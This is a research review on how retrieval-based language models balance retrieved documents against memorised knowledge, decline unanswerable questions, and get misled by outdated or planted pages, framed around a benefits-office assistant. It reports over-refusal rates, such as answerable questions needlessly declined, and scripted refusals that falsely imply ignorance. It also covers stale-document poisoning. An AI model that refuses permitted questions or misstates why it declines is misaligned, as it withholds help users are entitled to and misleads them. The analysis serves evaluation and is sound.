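Experiments disagree about how readily models follow a document that contradicts their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations, or regimes:

1. The model sees one document and a question. The quality of the document matters most.
2. The model's own answer is also in play, for instance because it has already given one. How well known the fact is matters most.
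3. The prompt tells the model which source to use. The instruction outweighs everything else.

The first part of the account is based on a comparison of earlier studies. In one, researchers changed a single name in a passage, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. In another, the passages were fluent text written around the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. When only one name is changed, the rest of the passage often still fits the original name, which may reveal the substitution. Jeripity Venkata did not test this explanation directly.

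An experiment supports the second part. The five models answered 450 questions after reading a false one-sentence document. In another run, they answered first without the document and then received it as a new source that contradicted their answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer when it had no instruction about which source to trust.

| Model | Document alone | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, well-known subjects |
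|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

The figures in the first column are high partly because the models often had no correct answer in memory to compete with the document. Without a document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. The other columns matter for conversational assistants, because a model may have answered from memory before the software finds the right page. Jeripity Venkata did not test whether a strict prompt still produces near-total compliance after the model has answered from memory.

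In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give reasons to doubt that a few rules can predict whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. They gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?", again with no instruction about which source to use. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53). The training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 in the Ministral 3 Instruct models.

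Wording mattered more than either. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. The frequency of a country's name in ordinary text, a rough measure of how well known the country is, predicted resistance to the document in 17 of the 31 models but not in Qwen3-32B. The popularity effect that Jeripity Venkata found in five models may therefore not hold in others.

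Fouilhé and colleagues also converted the output of each layer into probabilities for the two answers. The probabilities separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Earlier researchers had identified components that seemed to promote either memory or the supplied text. Fouilhé and colleagues describe later findings that these components can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so disabling one may not reliably suppress memory.

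In a 2025 keynote on her group's research, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein reported that documents were less likely to override a model's answer about a changeable fact than about one that never changes. This could be a particular problem for the benefits office, whose rates change every year. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a Wikidata entry to estimate how changeable a fact was, but that test mostly covered stable facts, such as who directed a film.

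### How much of the model's own knowledge gets through

Abbas and colleagues measured leakage in a more realistic setting, with five retrieved passages and a standard prompt for answers with citations. They chose a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. If the model still gave the original value, it must have come from memory. This happened in 1.2% of cases for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, 13.3% for the one with 14 billion parameters, and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

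The larger Qwen model also often gave both the false date from the passage and the date from its training, with an objection that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the passage, even though they include material the passage doesn't support. Of the 420 answers the researchers could classify, 56 gave only the date from training and 140 gave both, so 47% included information from outside the passage.

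Leakage was more common when the change was less plausible. The 14-billion-parameter model reverted to memory 8.5% of the time when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 17.6% of the time when the gap was more than a century. This suggests that a model is least likely to override the kind of plausible error that ordinary documents contain, such as an allowance that is £4 out of date.

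A model's own knowledge can also affect how well it reads. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing its names, dates and numbers, using rules to keep each version coherent. For example, casualties still had to add up to the stated total. Nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered questions about both the original and the fictitious articles.

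| Type of question | Change on fictitious documents, in percentage points | Models with a statistically significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Needs reasoning, answer differs between versions | −8.1 to −6.5 | 9 of 9 |
| Answer stated in the document, differs between versions | −9.3 to −1.9 | 6 of 9 |
| Needs reasoning, same answer in both versions | −6.0 to +1.5 | 3 of 9 |
| Needs reasoning, document lacks the answer | −5.5 to +4.2 | 1 of 9 |

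The models did better with familiar material, but rarely because they recited a remembered answer. When they got a reasoning question wrong on a fictitious document, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. The last row shows no consistent difference between real and fictitious documents in how often models declined unanswerable questions. If familiar names tempted models to answer from memory, they should have declined less often on the real articles.

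The cause of these drops in accuracy is uncertain. Remembered facts may help a model follow a familiar text, and invented names may also be harder to process. More reasoning did not remove the gap in GPT-OSS-20B, which was 3.1 points at the lowest effort setting and 4.4 at the highest. An operator with local documents can expect somewhat worse results than tests on famous topics suggest. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model on the fictitious documents, had an error rate of 7.7% on them, compared with 4.3% on the real articles.

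In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether models copy information less faithfully when it looks false to them. They built 2,847 small sets of facts from local Czech and Slovak knowledge. Some were true, some had real names or values in the wrong places, and some used invented ones. Nine open models turned each set into sentences in four languages, and another model, Kimi K3, rated the sentences from 1 to 5 for faithfulness.

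The effect was tiny: on average, false facts scored 0.049 points lower than true ones, and invented facts 0.030 lower. Among the largest models, false facts averaged 4.92 and true ones 4.94. Even this difference may come from the judge, Kimi K3. Compared with human annotators, it favored true facts over false ones by 0.19 points, several times the measured effect. A less accurate judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, put the penalty for false facts at 0.177, which could have been mistaken for clear evidence of disbelief. Telling the models to treat the input as authoritative didn't help.

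This result is only partly reassuring. Even the largest models correctly sorted the inputs into true, false and invented only 52% to 54% of the time, so many of the false facts may not have conflicted with anything they had learned. The average penalty of 0.049 could also come from rare but complete failures, with about one output in 80 dropping from a perfect score to the lowest. In one such failure, Llama 4 Scout was told to preserve every value exactly but replaced a false date for the Battle of White Mountain, 2013, with the true one, 1620.

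### What an operator can assume

With a strict prompt, the benefits office can assume that a current model will nearly always repeat an answer that a retrieved page states plainly, whether that answer is the outdated £84 or a correct figure. However, even if a model followed the document in all of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 failures in every 10,000 answers.

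The office can't assume the model will keep to the pages when they don't contain the answer, because Tao and Agrawal's models drew on memory about a third of the time in those cases. It also can't rely on another operator's results, because the outcome varied so much with the model and the wording of the question. A checker would catch some of the material drawn from memory, but at the error rates above it would also remove a good deal of correct guidance.

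The office can measure compliance on its own system using the method of Abbas and colleagues. Staff would make a test copy of the pages, change some figures that the model might know from training, and check whether it gives the original or the altered figures. They should also delete some answers from the copy, because a model that repeats every altered figure may still explain certified copies from memory when the pages no longer do.

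## When the documents do not contain the answer

A model restricted to its sources should decline a question its documents don't answer. It first has to notice that the answer is missing, which is hard because a search nearly always returns something on the right topic. If a claimant asks the benefits office's assistant what a certified copy is, the software will find the page that tells claimants to send one, even if no page explains what it is.

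### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal definition of when a text contains an answer. Let *Q* be the question and *C* the text the model receives. The pair (*Q*, *C*) has sufficient context if and only if some answer *A*′ is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. A plausible answer must be the right kind of thing, such as a location if the question is about someone's birthplace.

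The "according to" test for support checks whether a document backs a particular claim. This definition covers whether the documents support any answer to a question, so software can apply it before the model has written anything and without knowing the correct answer. As with support, the answer doesn't have to be true.

In the harder cases Joren and colleagues discuss, a reader may combine several facts but may not supply a missing link. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't settle where Bob was born, but it would if the text added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. If someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the text describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, the context is sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question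 about Ali's country, since there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. This relies on knowing that no train runs from Texas to Marseille, so the definition allows a little background knowledge, and readers can disagree about how much.

Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory counts as insufficient. For the benefits office, this gives the following results.

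| Question | Sufficient context? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much is the weekly allowance? | Yes | A page gives £84, although the figure is out of date. |
| What is a certified copy? | No | No page explains the term. |
| How long do I have to ask for a review? | No | One page gives 21 days and another gives 30. |
| Does the office open on Saturdays? | No | No page gives the opening hours. |

Joren and colleagues used a language model as a rater to apply the definition to large collections. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. A simple check for whether the text contained the known correct answer matched them on 81%.

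### Correct answers from insufficient documents

Joren and colleagues then tested several models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions came from three public collections, and many required facts from more than one passage. When the context was insufficient, the leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time.

Joren and colleagues counted these answers as successes because they wanted models to combine the documents with their own knowledge. Many of them would break a rule that restricts the model to its sources. The researchers sorted the answers by how the model might have reached the right answer. The last column below shows the result of applying the strict rule to each type.

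| How the model may have been right | Example | Would the strict rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| It had learned the answer in training. | Any question it also answered correctly with no documents | No |
| It guessed between two options. | Whether the United States has a total eclipse this year | No |
| It supplied a missing fact. | The text names a film's actresses but not the television role that the question asks about. | No |
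| It inferred a missing link. | The text calls *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* a video game, and the model infers that it belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. | Doubtful |
| It guessed what an unclear question meant. | Who is married to "a cast member" of a film with many cast members | Doubtful |
| It cross-referenced long lists. | How many cyclists won three particular races in the same year | Yes, if the lists are complete |
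| The rater made a mistake. | Text that was sufficient after all | Possibly |

Joren and colleagues believe that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers models gave when the documents were insufficient. It doesn't explain all of them, because models had answered some of the same questions wrongly with no documents. An incomplete page can supply the one fact a model lacked, and a strict rule prevents those correct answers too.

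Because some of the answers were guesses, 35% to 62% is also a poor estimate of how much the models had learned. A model that guesses at yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, and a user can't tell a guess from an answer the model had good grounds for.

Supplying documents also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any accompanying text may make a model more confident, even when the text doesn't answer the question.

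Some of that fall is desirable because the documents did answer some of the questions. In one of the collections, Musique, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of questions, so a model that declined only when it should would decline that share. Claude's rate of 52% is about right, although it may have declined the wrong questions, while Gemini's 18.6% is much too low. The models also gave wrong answers more often than they declined, even when the context was sufficient, which is more direct evidence of overconfidence.

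Joren and colleagues tried to train open models to decline by fine-tuning them on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the correct answers. The models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined, and in some versions Mistral 3 declined more but also gave fewer correct answers. The researchers had more success with selective generation, which uses the rater's verdict and the model's own confidence to decide which answers to withhold, but it still allows some answers that the documents don't support.

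### How much a strict prompt suppresses

In September 2026, Canedo reported what happens when a model is barred from using its own knowledge and has nothing to read. Joren and colleagues did not test such a ban. Six models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered 125 questions based on Wikidata, normally with about 50 short factual statements per question. In one condition, the line "No facts are available" replaced the statements.

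Canedo scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an answer includes words that aren't in the correct answer or omits words that are. When given no facts, the models scored 0.035 with the strict prompt and 0.299 without the restriction. A differently worded strict prompt gave 0.019, so the effect doesn't depend on one choice of words.

These models appear to have followed the rule much more closely than Tao and Agrawal's, which often answered from memory when a passage lacked the answer. Both the models and the task were different. Tao and Agrawal's passages were often close to the topic, which makes a missing answer harder to notice than it is with "No facts are available." Canedo's strict prompt also required the model to list the facts it had used, which is difficult when it has none. Scores were just as low, at 0.005, when the models received statements belonging to a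 different question, where the missing answer is also easy to notice. The benefits office's search will usually return something closer to Tao and Agrawal's passages, so the office shouldn't expect the near-total compliance that Canedo found.

The comparison between 0.035 and 0.299 has other limits:

- It describes an empty context. A working search nearly always returns something, and when it returns the right page, the model has an answer to give. The figures don't measure what the restriction costs a working system.
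- The 0.299 came from a third prompt, which was neither the strict one nor the permissive one. It told the models to answer to the best of their knowledge. The two prompts may therefore have differed in more than the restriction.
- F1 gives zero both to a refusal and to a completely wrong answer. Canedo interprets the low scores as models declining, but the scores alone can't show how many errors the restriction prevented.

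The last of these matters most for judging the rule. A score of 0.299 means that most of what the unrestricted models wrote was wrong, incomplete or missing, so the fall to 0.035 is a smaller loss than it may seem. If the models attempted every question and 0.299 is a rough value for *p*, the chance that an answer from outside the documents is right, then the threshold *p*/(1 − *p*) is about 0.43. The restriction is then worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right one does good. A different set of questions could reverse that conclusion.

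Canedo also tested the permissive prompt with facts from a different question. The models scored 0.231 on average, with 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. Permission to use its own knowledge therefore helps a model only on questions it can answer unaided.

### What the restriction costs when the documents are right

Canedo also tried to measure this by giving the models the correct facts with either the strict or the permissive prompt. The attempt failed because of the answer format. The strict prompt required models to begin with "Answer:", while the permissive prompt let them write ordinary prose. The scoring program looked for the "Answer:" line and, if there wasn't one, used a second method for reading free text.

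The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower than the permissive one with the second method switched on, and 0.039 higher with it switched off. Both differences were statistically significant, and both came from the same answers. The second method had recovered 76 answers, all written under the permissive prompt. More data would not help, because the prompt controls the format and the format affects the score. A fair test would need two prompts that ask for the same format and differ only in the restriction. Any operator who compares a strict prompt with a permissive one can run into the same problem, since strict prompts often include rules on layout and citation.

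A related mistake led Canedo to retract a finding. In the original comparison, the models that received facts had the strict prompt, while the models without facts were told to answer to the best of their knowledge, so only the latter could use what they already knew. On questions that needed three or four steps, the facts seemed to make the answers worse, and Canedo took this as a sign that they interfered with reasoning. When both sides had the strict prompt, the facts no longer appeared harmful.

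| Prompt with facts | Prompt without facts | Apparent effect of the facts, three steps | Apparent effect of the facts, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Best of its knowledge | −0.082 | −0.338 |
| Strict | Strict | +0.268 | +0.147 (may be chance) |
| Permissive | Best of its knowledge | +0.061 (may be chance) | −0.120 |

The second row uses matching prompts, so it is the right test of whether facts help a restricted model, but not of whether a restricted assistant is better than an ordinary one. A model that may not use its own knowledge and has no text to draw on will score close to zero, so almost any relevant text will look helpful by comparison. The last row suggests that facts may sometimes lower scores even under a permissive prompt, but its two prompts don't match, and only 12 questions needed four steps.

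The comparison in the first row is relevant to an operator choosing between a restricted assistant with documents and an unrestricted one without them. The error was attributing a difference to the facts alone when the prompt also contributed to it. Canedo's results for the two sets of questions suggest when each choice works better.

| Question set | Sets of facts that contained the answer | Strict prompt with facts | No restriction, no facts |
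|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD (one or two steps) | 76 of 82 | 0.710 | 0.231 |
| QALD (three or more steps) | 16 of 43 | 0.270 | 0.427 |

Where the facts nearly always contained the answer, the restricted models did about three times as well. Where the facts usually lacked the answer, the restricted models did worse than the same models with no facts and no restriction. The sets differ in difficulty and in how many correct answers each question has, so coverage may not explain the whole difference. The results are still a good reason to measure how often a document collection contains the answer before restricting a model to it.

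Retrieving more text can improve coverage. In another experiment, Canedo kept the facts needed for the answer and replaced all the others with irrelevant ones. The score changed by only 0.003, which suggests that a wider search does little harm if it catches the right passage. However, that test used short database facts. Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found in *GaRAGe* that answers based on real search results got worse as the share of relevant passages fell. On their measure of whether an answer addressed the question and relied only on relevant passages, Amazon's Nova Pro scored 75.3% when more than two-thirds of the passages were relevant and 43.9% when fewer than a third were. Some of that gap may be due to harder questions, since obscure topics produce fewer relevant results.

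### Declining the right questions

GaRAGe also measures how often models decline to answer when they should. Sorodoc and colleagues collected 2,366 questions with search results from the web and from private collections, including the emails of Enron employees. Professional annotators labelled more than 35,000 passages and identified 427 questions for which the results were not good enough to write an answer. The researchers instructed models to answer only from the search results, gave them a sentence to use if the results were insufficient, and repeated in capital letters that they must not use outside information.

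GPT-4o did best, declining 31.1% of those 427 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 25.3%, and Mistral, the worst model, declined 5.2%. Needless refusals were rare. When the results were sufficient, GPT-4o declined 2.3% of the time, and no model declined more than 3.3%.

These figures may exaggerate how often the models answered without support from their sources. Another model classified every response as either an attempt or a refusal, so a long answer that gave related information and noted a gap could count as an attempt. For some of the 427 questions, the only problem with the search results was that they were out of date. Joren and colleagues' definition can count an outdated page as sufficient context, and a model that repeated it would be following the rule.

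A test published later the same year gave a very different picture of GPT-4o. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started with questions that the leading models in their study had all answered correctly. They then used language models to alter the question or its documents in one of 176 ways. The alterations introduced six kinds of defect:

- wording with more than one meaning
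- contradictory facts
- missing information
- a question that assumes something false
- the wrong level of detail, such as asking for a city's average income when the text gives two people's salaries
- a request for an opinion or prediction that facts can't settle

A mild defect left the question answerable, while a moderate or severe one was meant to make it unanswerable. Muhamed and colleagues tested over 30 models, prompting them either to answer or to reply with a code for the defect. With a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. With ten passages per question, DeepSeek-R1 had the best, at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 36.1%.

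To score on this measure, a model had to decline and give the right code for the reason. If it gave missing information as the reason when the problem was ambiguity, the refusal counted as a failure, even though it would have protected a user from a bad answer. The rates of wrongly declining and wrongly answering are more useful to an operator. These are the single-document results.

| Model | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
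|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models | 32% to 42% | About 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

Models that answered fewer unanswerable questions tended to decline more answerable ones, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two kinds of error. Suppose the benefits office receives 100 questions and its pages can't answer 20 of them. At these rates, GPT-4o would decline about 50 of the 80 answerable questions and answer about 1 of the 20 unanswerable ones, while o4-mini would decline about 14 and answer about 4. Choosing GPT-4o would prevent about three bad answers but add 36 needless refusals, so it makes sense only if a bad answer is more than ten times as harmful as a needless refusal.

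The office would probably not see rates like these in practice. GPT-4o declined 62.8% of answerable questions in RefusalBench and 2.3% in GaRAGe, and the model alone can't explain a gap that large. Every answerable question in RefusalBench had a mild defect, and the prompt listed the codes for declining, which may have led models to look for problems. GaRAGe used ordinary questions and mentioned refusal in one sentence of its prompt. An operator therefore has to measure refusals with its own prompt and its users' questions.

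Missing information was the easiest defect for models to identify, with accuracy between 76% and 98% on single documents. That is encouraging for questions like the one about certified copies, but part of this accuracy comes from models overusing the code. Models gave missing information as the reason in a quarter of all responses, and in many of those the defect was actually ambiguity or the level of detail. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on missing information and below 52% on every other defect. The level of detail was the hardest to identify, and no model got more than 31.1% of those cases right. For example, a claimant might ask how long this office takes to process claims when the page gives only a national average, and a model that repeats the average would be quoting an approved page without answering the question.

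Language models wrote RefusalBench's defects, which may be tidier than those in real documents. An expert checked 180 items from each version and rejected about 7% of the single-document items and 12% of the others.

Letting Claude 4 Sonnet use up to 4,096 extra tokens (words or parts of words) to think raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training had a larger effect on a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2, whose refusal accuracy became 3.4 times as high after it was trained on pairs of better and worse responses.

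Developers can also build the decision to decline into the system. *BERAG* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about images. The system weighs a "no document" option against the documents it has retrieved, and declines if that option is the most probable. The better of two trained versions made the right decision 93.2% of the time with one retrieved document and 83.3% with five. But its search often failed, so a system that declined everything would also have been right quite often. When the right document is missing, *BERAG* counts any answer as wrong, even a true one. This scoring rule fits source restriction well.

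GaRAGe and RefusalBench tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may decline more accurately. The trade-off between the two kinds of error will likely outlast these percentages, because any system that cannot tell whether a page answers a question has to favor either answering or declining.

### What a refusal tells the user

Even a correct refusal can mislead. A claimant who asks what a certified copy is could receive any of these replies.

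| Reply | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| "I don't know what a certified copy is." | The model could have explained it if the prompt had allowed it to. |
| "Our guidance doesn't explain certified copies." | A page does explain them, but the search missed it. |
| "I can't help with that." | The claimant can't tell whether the question is improper, unanswerable or simply outside the pages. |
| "I can only use the office's guidance, and I didn't find an explanation there." | This is accurate whether the page is missing or the search failed. |

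The first reply is often false. Canedo's models scored far higher without the restriction than with it, so they could produce at least some of the answers they withheld. A claimant who believes the reply may also conclude that the term is obscure, when any solicitor or search engine could explain it. The second reply is safer but still goes beyond what the model can establish, because the model was given only a few passages from the collection. With the last reply, the claimant knows that the limit is in the assistant's sources, so it is worth rephrasing the question or asking someone else.

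An operator who scripts a refusal can unintentionally instruct a model to say something false. OpenAI's strict prompt makes the model reply that it lacks the information, which a user could easily take to mean that it doesn't know. Sorodoc and colleagues supplied a more accurate sentence, that the model "cannot find sufficient information to answer the question", but it doesn't mention that the model was forbidden to look elsewhere.

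An accurate refusal can also mislead. If a claimant in hospital asks whether the office can extend the review deadline, and the assistant replies that the guidance doesn't mention extensions, the claimant may assume that there aren't any. But the office may have discretion that the pages don't cover. The assistant would prevent the misunderstanding by adding that staff may be able to help, provided the pages support that statement.

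*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, copy dated January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. A model should generally follow a business's restrictive instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. For example, if an airline tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, the assistant should assume that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and should tell customers that it can't discuss the subject. An instruction to answer only from a benefits office's pages would easily meet this standard.

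However, some protections for users apply by default whatever the business says. The model should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, "so they can seek assistance elsewhere". It doesn't have to give its reasons, but it shouldn't hide that it is declining or pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best. Askell and Carlsmith also hold that Claude should almost never lie, although it may keep information to itself. By that standard, the office's assistant may withhold the explanation of certified copies but shouldn't pretend not to know it.

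These statements describe what Anthropic intends, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. They also leave much to the operator. A bare "I can't help with that" satisfies the rule about telling users when Claude can't help, but it gives the claimant much less information than a reply that explains the restriction.

### Withholding an urgent fact

In the earlier calculation of when the restriction is worthwhile, a refusal had a value of zero. If a refusal instead does *r* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the restriction is worthwhile when *c*(1 − *p*) > *p* + *r*, or *c* > (*p* + *r*)/(1 − *p*), where *c* is the relative harm of a wrong answer. For a question the model gets right nine times in ten (*p* = 0.9), *c* has to exceed 19 instead of 9 if *r* is 1. Helpful refusals strengthen the case for the rule because they lower this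 threshold, which falls to 4 if the refusal sends the claimant somewhere that provides half the benefit of a right answer (*r* = −0.5).

When someone's safety is at stake, *r* can be very large. Suppose a claimant writes that their gas heater has been making them dizzy and asks whether the office will pay for a new one. A page on heating grants answers the question, so the context is sufficient and the assistant has no reason to decline. But the page doesn't mention that dizziness near a gas heater can be a sign of carbon monoxide poisoning, and that the claimant should get into fresh air and call for help. The model very probably learned this in training, but under a strict prompt it can't tell the claimant. If withholding the warning does 50 times as much harm as giving it does good, then at the same accuracy the rule is justified only if a wrong warning is at least 509 times as harmful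 as a right one is useful.

The claimant gets a complete, well-supported answer about grants and no sign that the assistant has left anything out. The claimant would at least have learned from a refusal that something was missing. Tests such as GaRAGe and RefusalBench can't detect this kind of omission because they check only whether the documents answer the user's question.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when there is a risk to human life, whatever the operator's instructions. Askell and Carlsmith accept that a business can limit what Claude will help with, but they object to its using Claude against its own users. They say an operator's instructions can't justify, for example, withholding information in ways that damage users' interests or preventing users from getting help they urgently need.

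The exception for risks to life clearly covers the gas heater, but other urgent cases are less clear. A claimant facing eviction the next morning might ask about a late payment, and the model might have learned in training that some courts offer free legal advice on the day of a hearing. Nobody's life is in immediate danger, and the model could be wrong about the local court, but the claimant may not find the information elsewhere in time. The operator needs to decide whether the model should mention it, because a prompt with only the instruction "use the documents" treats urgent and trivial facts the same way.

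Adding a page on carbon monoxide to the collection would give the warning a source, but a search for heating grants might not retrieve that page. A standing exception in the prompt for dangers to life is more reliable, and short enough for the office's staff to approve word for word. The office should also put an approved list of places to get help in every prompt, because under a strict rule even telling a claimant to ask a solicitor or a free advice service needs a source. Without the list, an assistant that obeys the rule may correctly decline to answer but be unable to tell the claimant where to go.

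## When an approved document is out of date or wrong

A restricted model has a reason to decline when its documents don't contain the answer, but if an approved page contains a wrong answer, such as the benefits office's outdated £84 rate, the model can repeat it. If the model learned in training that the rate is now £88, a permissive prompt would at least let it say so. The strict prompt prevents the model from using its own knowledge to check the page and provides no other check.

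Neither a claimant who follows the link nor a program that deletes unsupported sentences will catch the error, because the page gives the same figure. The citation may make the claimant more confident that £84 is correct.

Some wrong pages are out of date, like the one with last year's rate. Others were wrong from the start because somebody mistyped a figure or misread the rules. Anyone who can edit the collection could also plant a false statement, and a model that follows its documents would repeat that too.

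### How often outdated text replaces a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals, questions whose correct answer changed when official guidance or rules changed. Of these, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. A typical legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. For each question, the researchers used dated official sources to write two short documents in the same format, one supporting the current answer and one the old.

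They define poisoning as a case in which a model answers correctly with no document and then wrongly after reading an outdated one. The poisoning rate is

*P* = (1 / |*E*|) · Σ 1[*a*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ], summed over the questions *i* in *E*

Here *E* is the set of questions that the model answers correctly without a document, and |*E*| is the number of them. The model's answer to question *i* after reading the outdated document is *a*ᵢ, and the current answer is *y*ᵢ. The term in square brackets is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. The formula excludes questions that the model got wrong without a document, so it measures only the errors that the document caused.

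The neutral prompt showed the document under a heading with its year and gave no instruction. Another version added the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". On the medical questions, the outdated document overturned 19 of Qwen2.5-7B's 51 correct answers (37%) with the neutral prompt and 38 (75%) with the instruction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 16 of 53 (30%) and 35 (66%). With the instruction, each model lost 19 more correct answers and recovered none of those it had lost with the neutral prompt.

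That instruction is close to source restriction, but it only tells the model to favour the document when there is a conflict and doesn't forbid adding material from memory. A strict prompt would probably overturn at least as many answers, since Jeripity Venkata's models repeated false one-sentence documents every time when told to answer only from them. But the restriction doesn't cause all the damage, since half of the answers that Qwen2.5-7B lost under the instruction were also lost without it.

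Labels can have a similar effect. When the researchers put the heading "most current" on the outdated document and gave the models no instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's poisoning rate rose from 37% to 61%, although Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. An operator who introduces every retrieved page as current approved guidance may cause the same problem when a page is out of date.

The instruction had less effect outside medicine. The table gives poisoning rates as percentages. The prompt that included the instruction also described the document as "most current".

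| Area | Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | Qwen2.5-7B, told to follow | Llama 3.1 8B, neutral | Llama 3.1 8B, told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44 | 62 | 17 | 20 |
| Software | 29 | 35 | 16 | 29 |
| Platform policy | 41 | 54 | 15 | 42 |

Each cell covers only 37 to 60 questions, so chance could explain several of these gaps, but all six point the same way.

Larger models were no safer when told to follow the document. Qwen2.5-72B lost 85% of its correct medical answers and Llama 3.1 70B lost 91%. Ahmed and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which correctly answered 92% to 100% of the questions in each area without documents. When given one outdated document, it gave wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously answered correctly, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The software and policy samples are too small to give reliable rates. The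 medical result is much more reliable, and it shows that an outdated document can lead a model to give an old answer to a question it answers correctly without documents.

### What current documents are worth

Following the document, which did the harm described above, also improves answers when the document is current. In trials that used the instruction to follow the document, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical documents with current ones. Four of six open models then gave the current answer to all 87 questions, and the other two missed one each. No correct answer became wrong. The current documents corrected between 97% and 100% of the answers that the models had got wrong without them. Qwen2.5-7B had made 36 errors, and the documents fixed 35 of them.

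A model's own knowledge is also weakest on recent changes, where an operator would most want a check on the approved documents. The researchers compared the 87 medical reversals with 33 older ones. Without documents, all 12 models in this comparison answered between 88% and 100% of the older questions correctly. On the recent ones, scores ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek V3, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 87%. The recent questions may be harder, but a model that finished training before a rule changed can't have learned the new rule in training.

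Results with live search are similar. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on questions about changing facts, with and without web search. Search improved every model's overall accuracy, even though the web is full of old pages. GPT-5.4 rose from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 34.0% to 64.6%.

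Following the documents therefore improves accuracy only if few enough of them are out of date. Let *a* be the model's accuracy with no documents, *b* its accuracy when the document is outdated, and *s* the share of questions for which the search returns an outdated document. If a current document always produces the right answer, following the documents gives an accuracy of (1 − *s*) + *s* · *b*. This is higher than *a* when *s* < (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). If we assume that an outdated document never corrects an error, the medical results give the following limits on *s*.

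| Model | Right with no document (*a*) | Right with an outdated document (*b*) | Largest tolerable share of outdated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 9% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 7% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 10% | 5% |

The last row also assumes that GPT-5.5 answered all 87 medical questions and would follow current documents as reliably as the open models did. The tolerable share of out-of-date documents falls as the model's own knowledge improves. Qwen2.5-7B would do better without the retrieved documents once nearly half of them were out of date, and GPT-5.5 would once one in twenty were.

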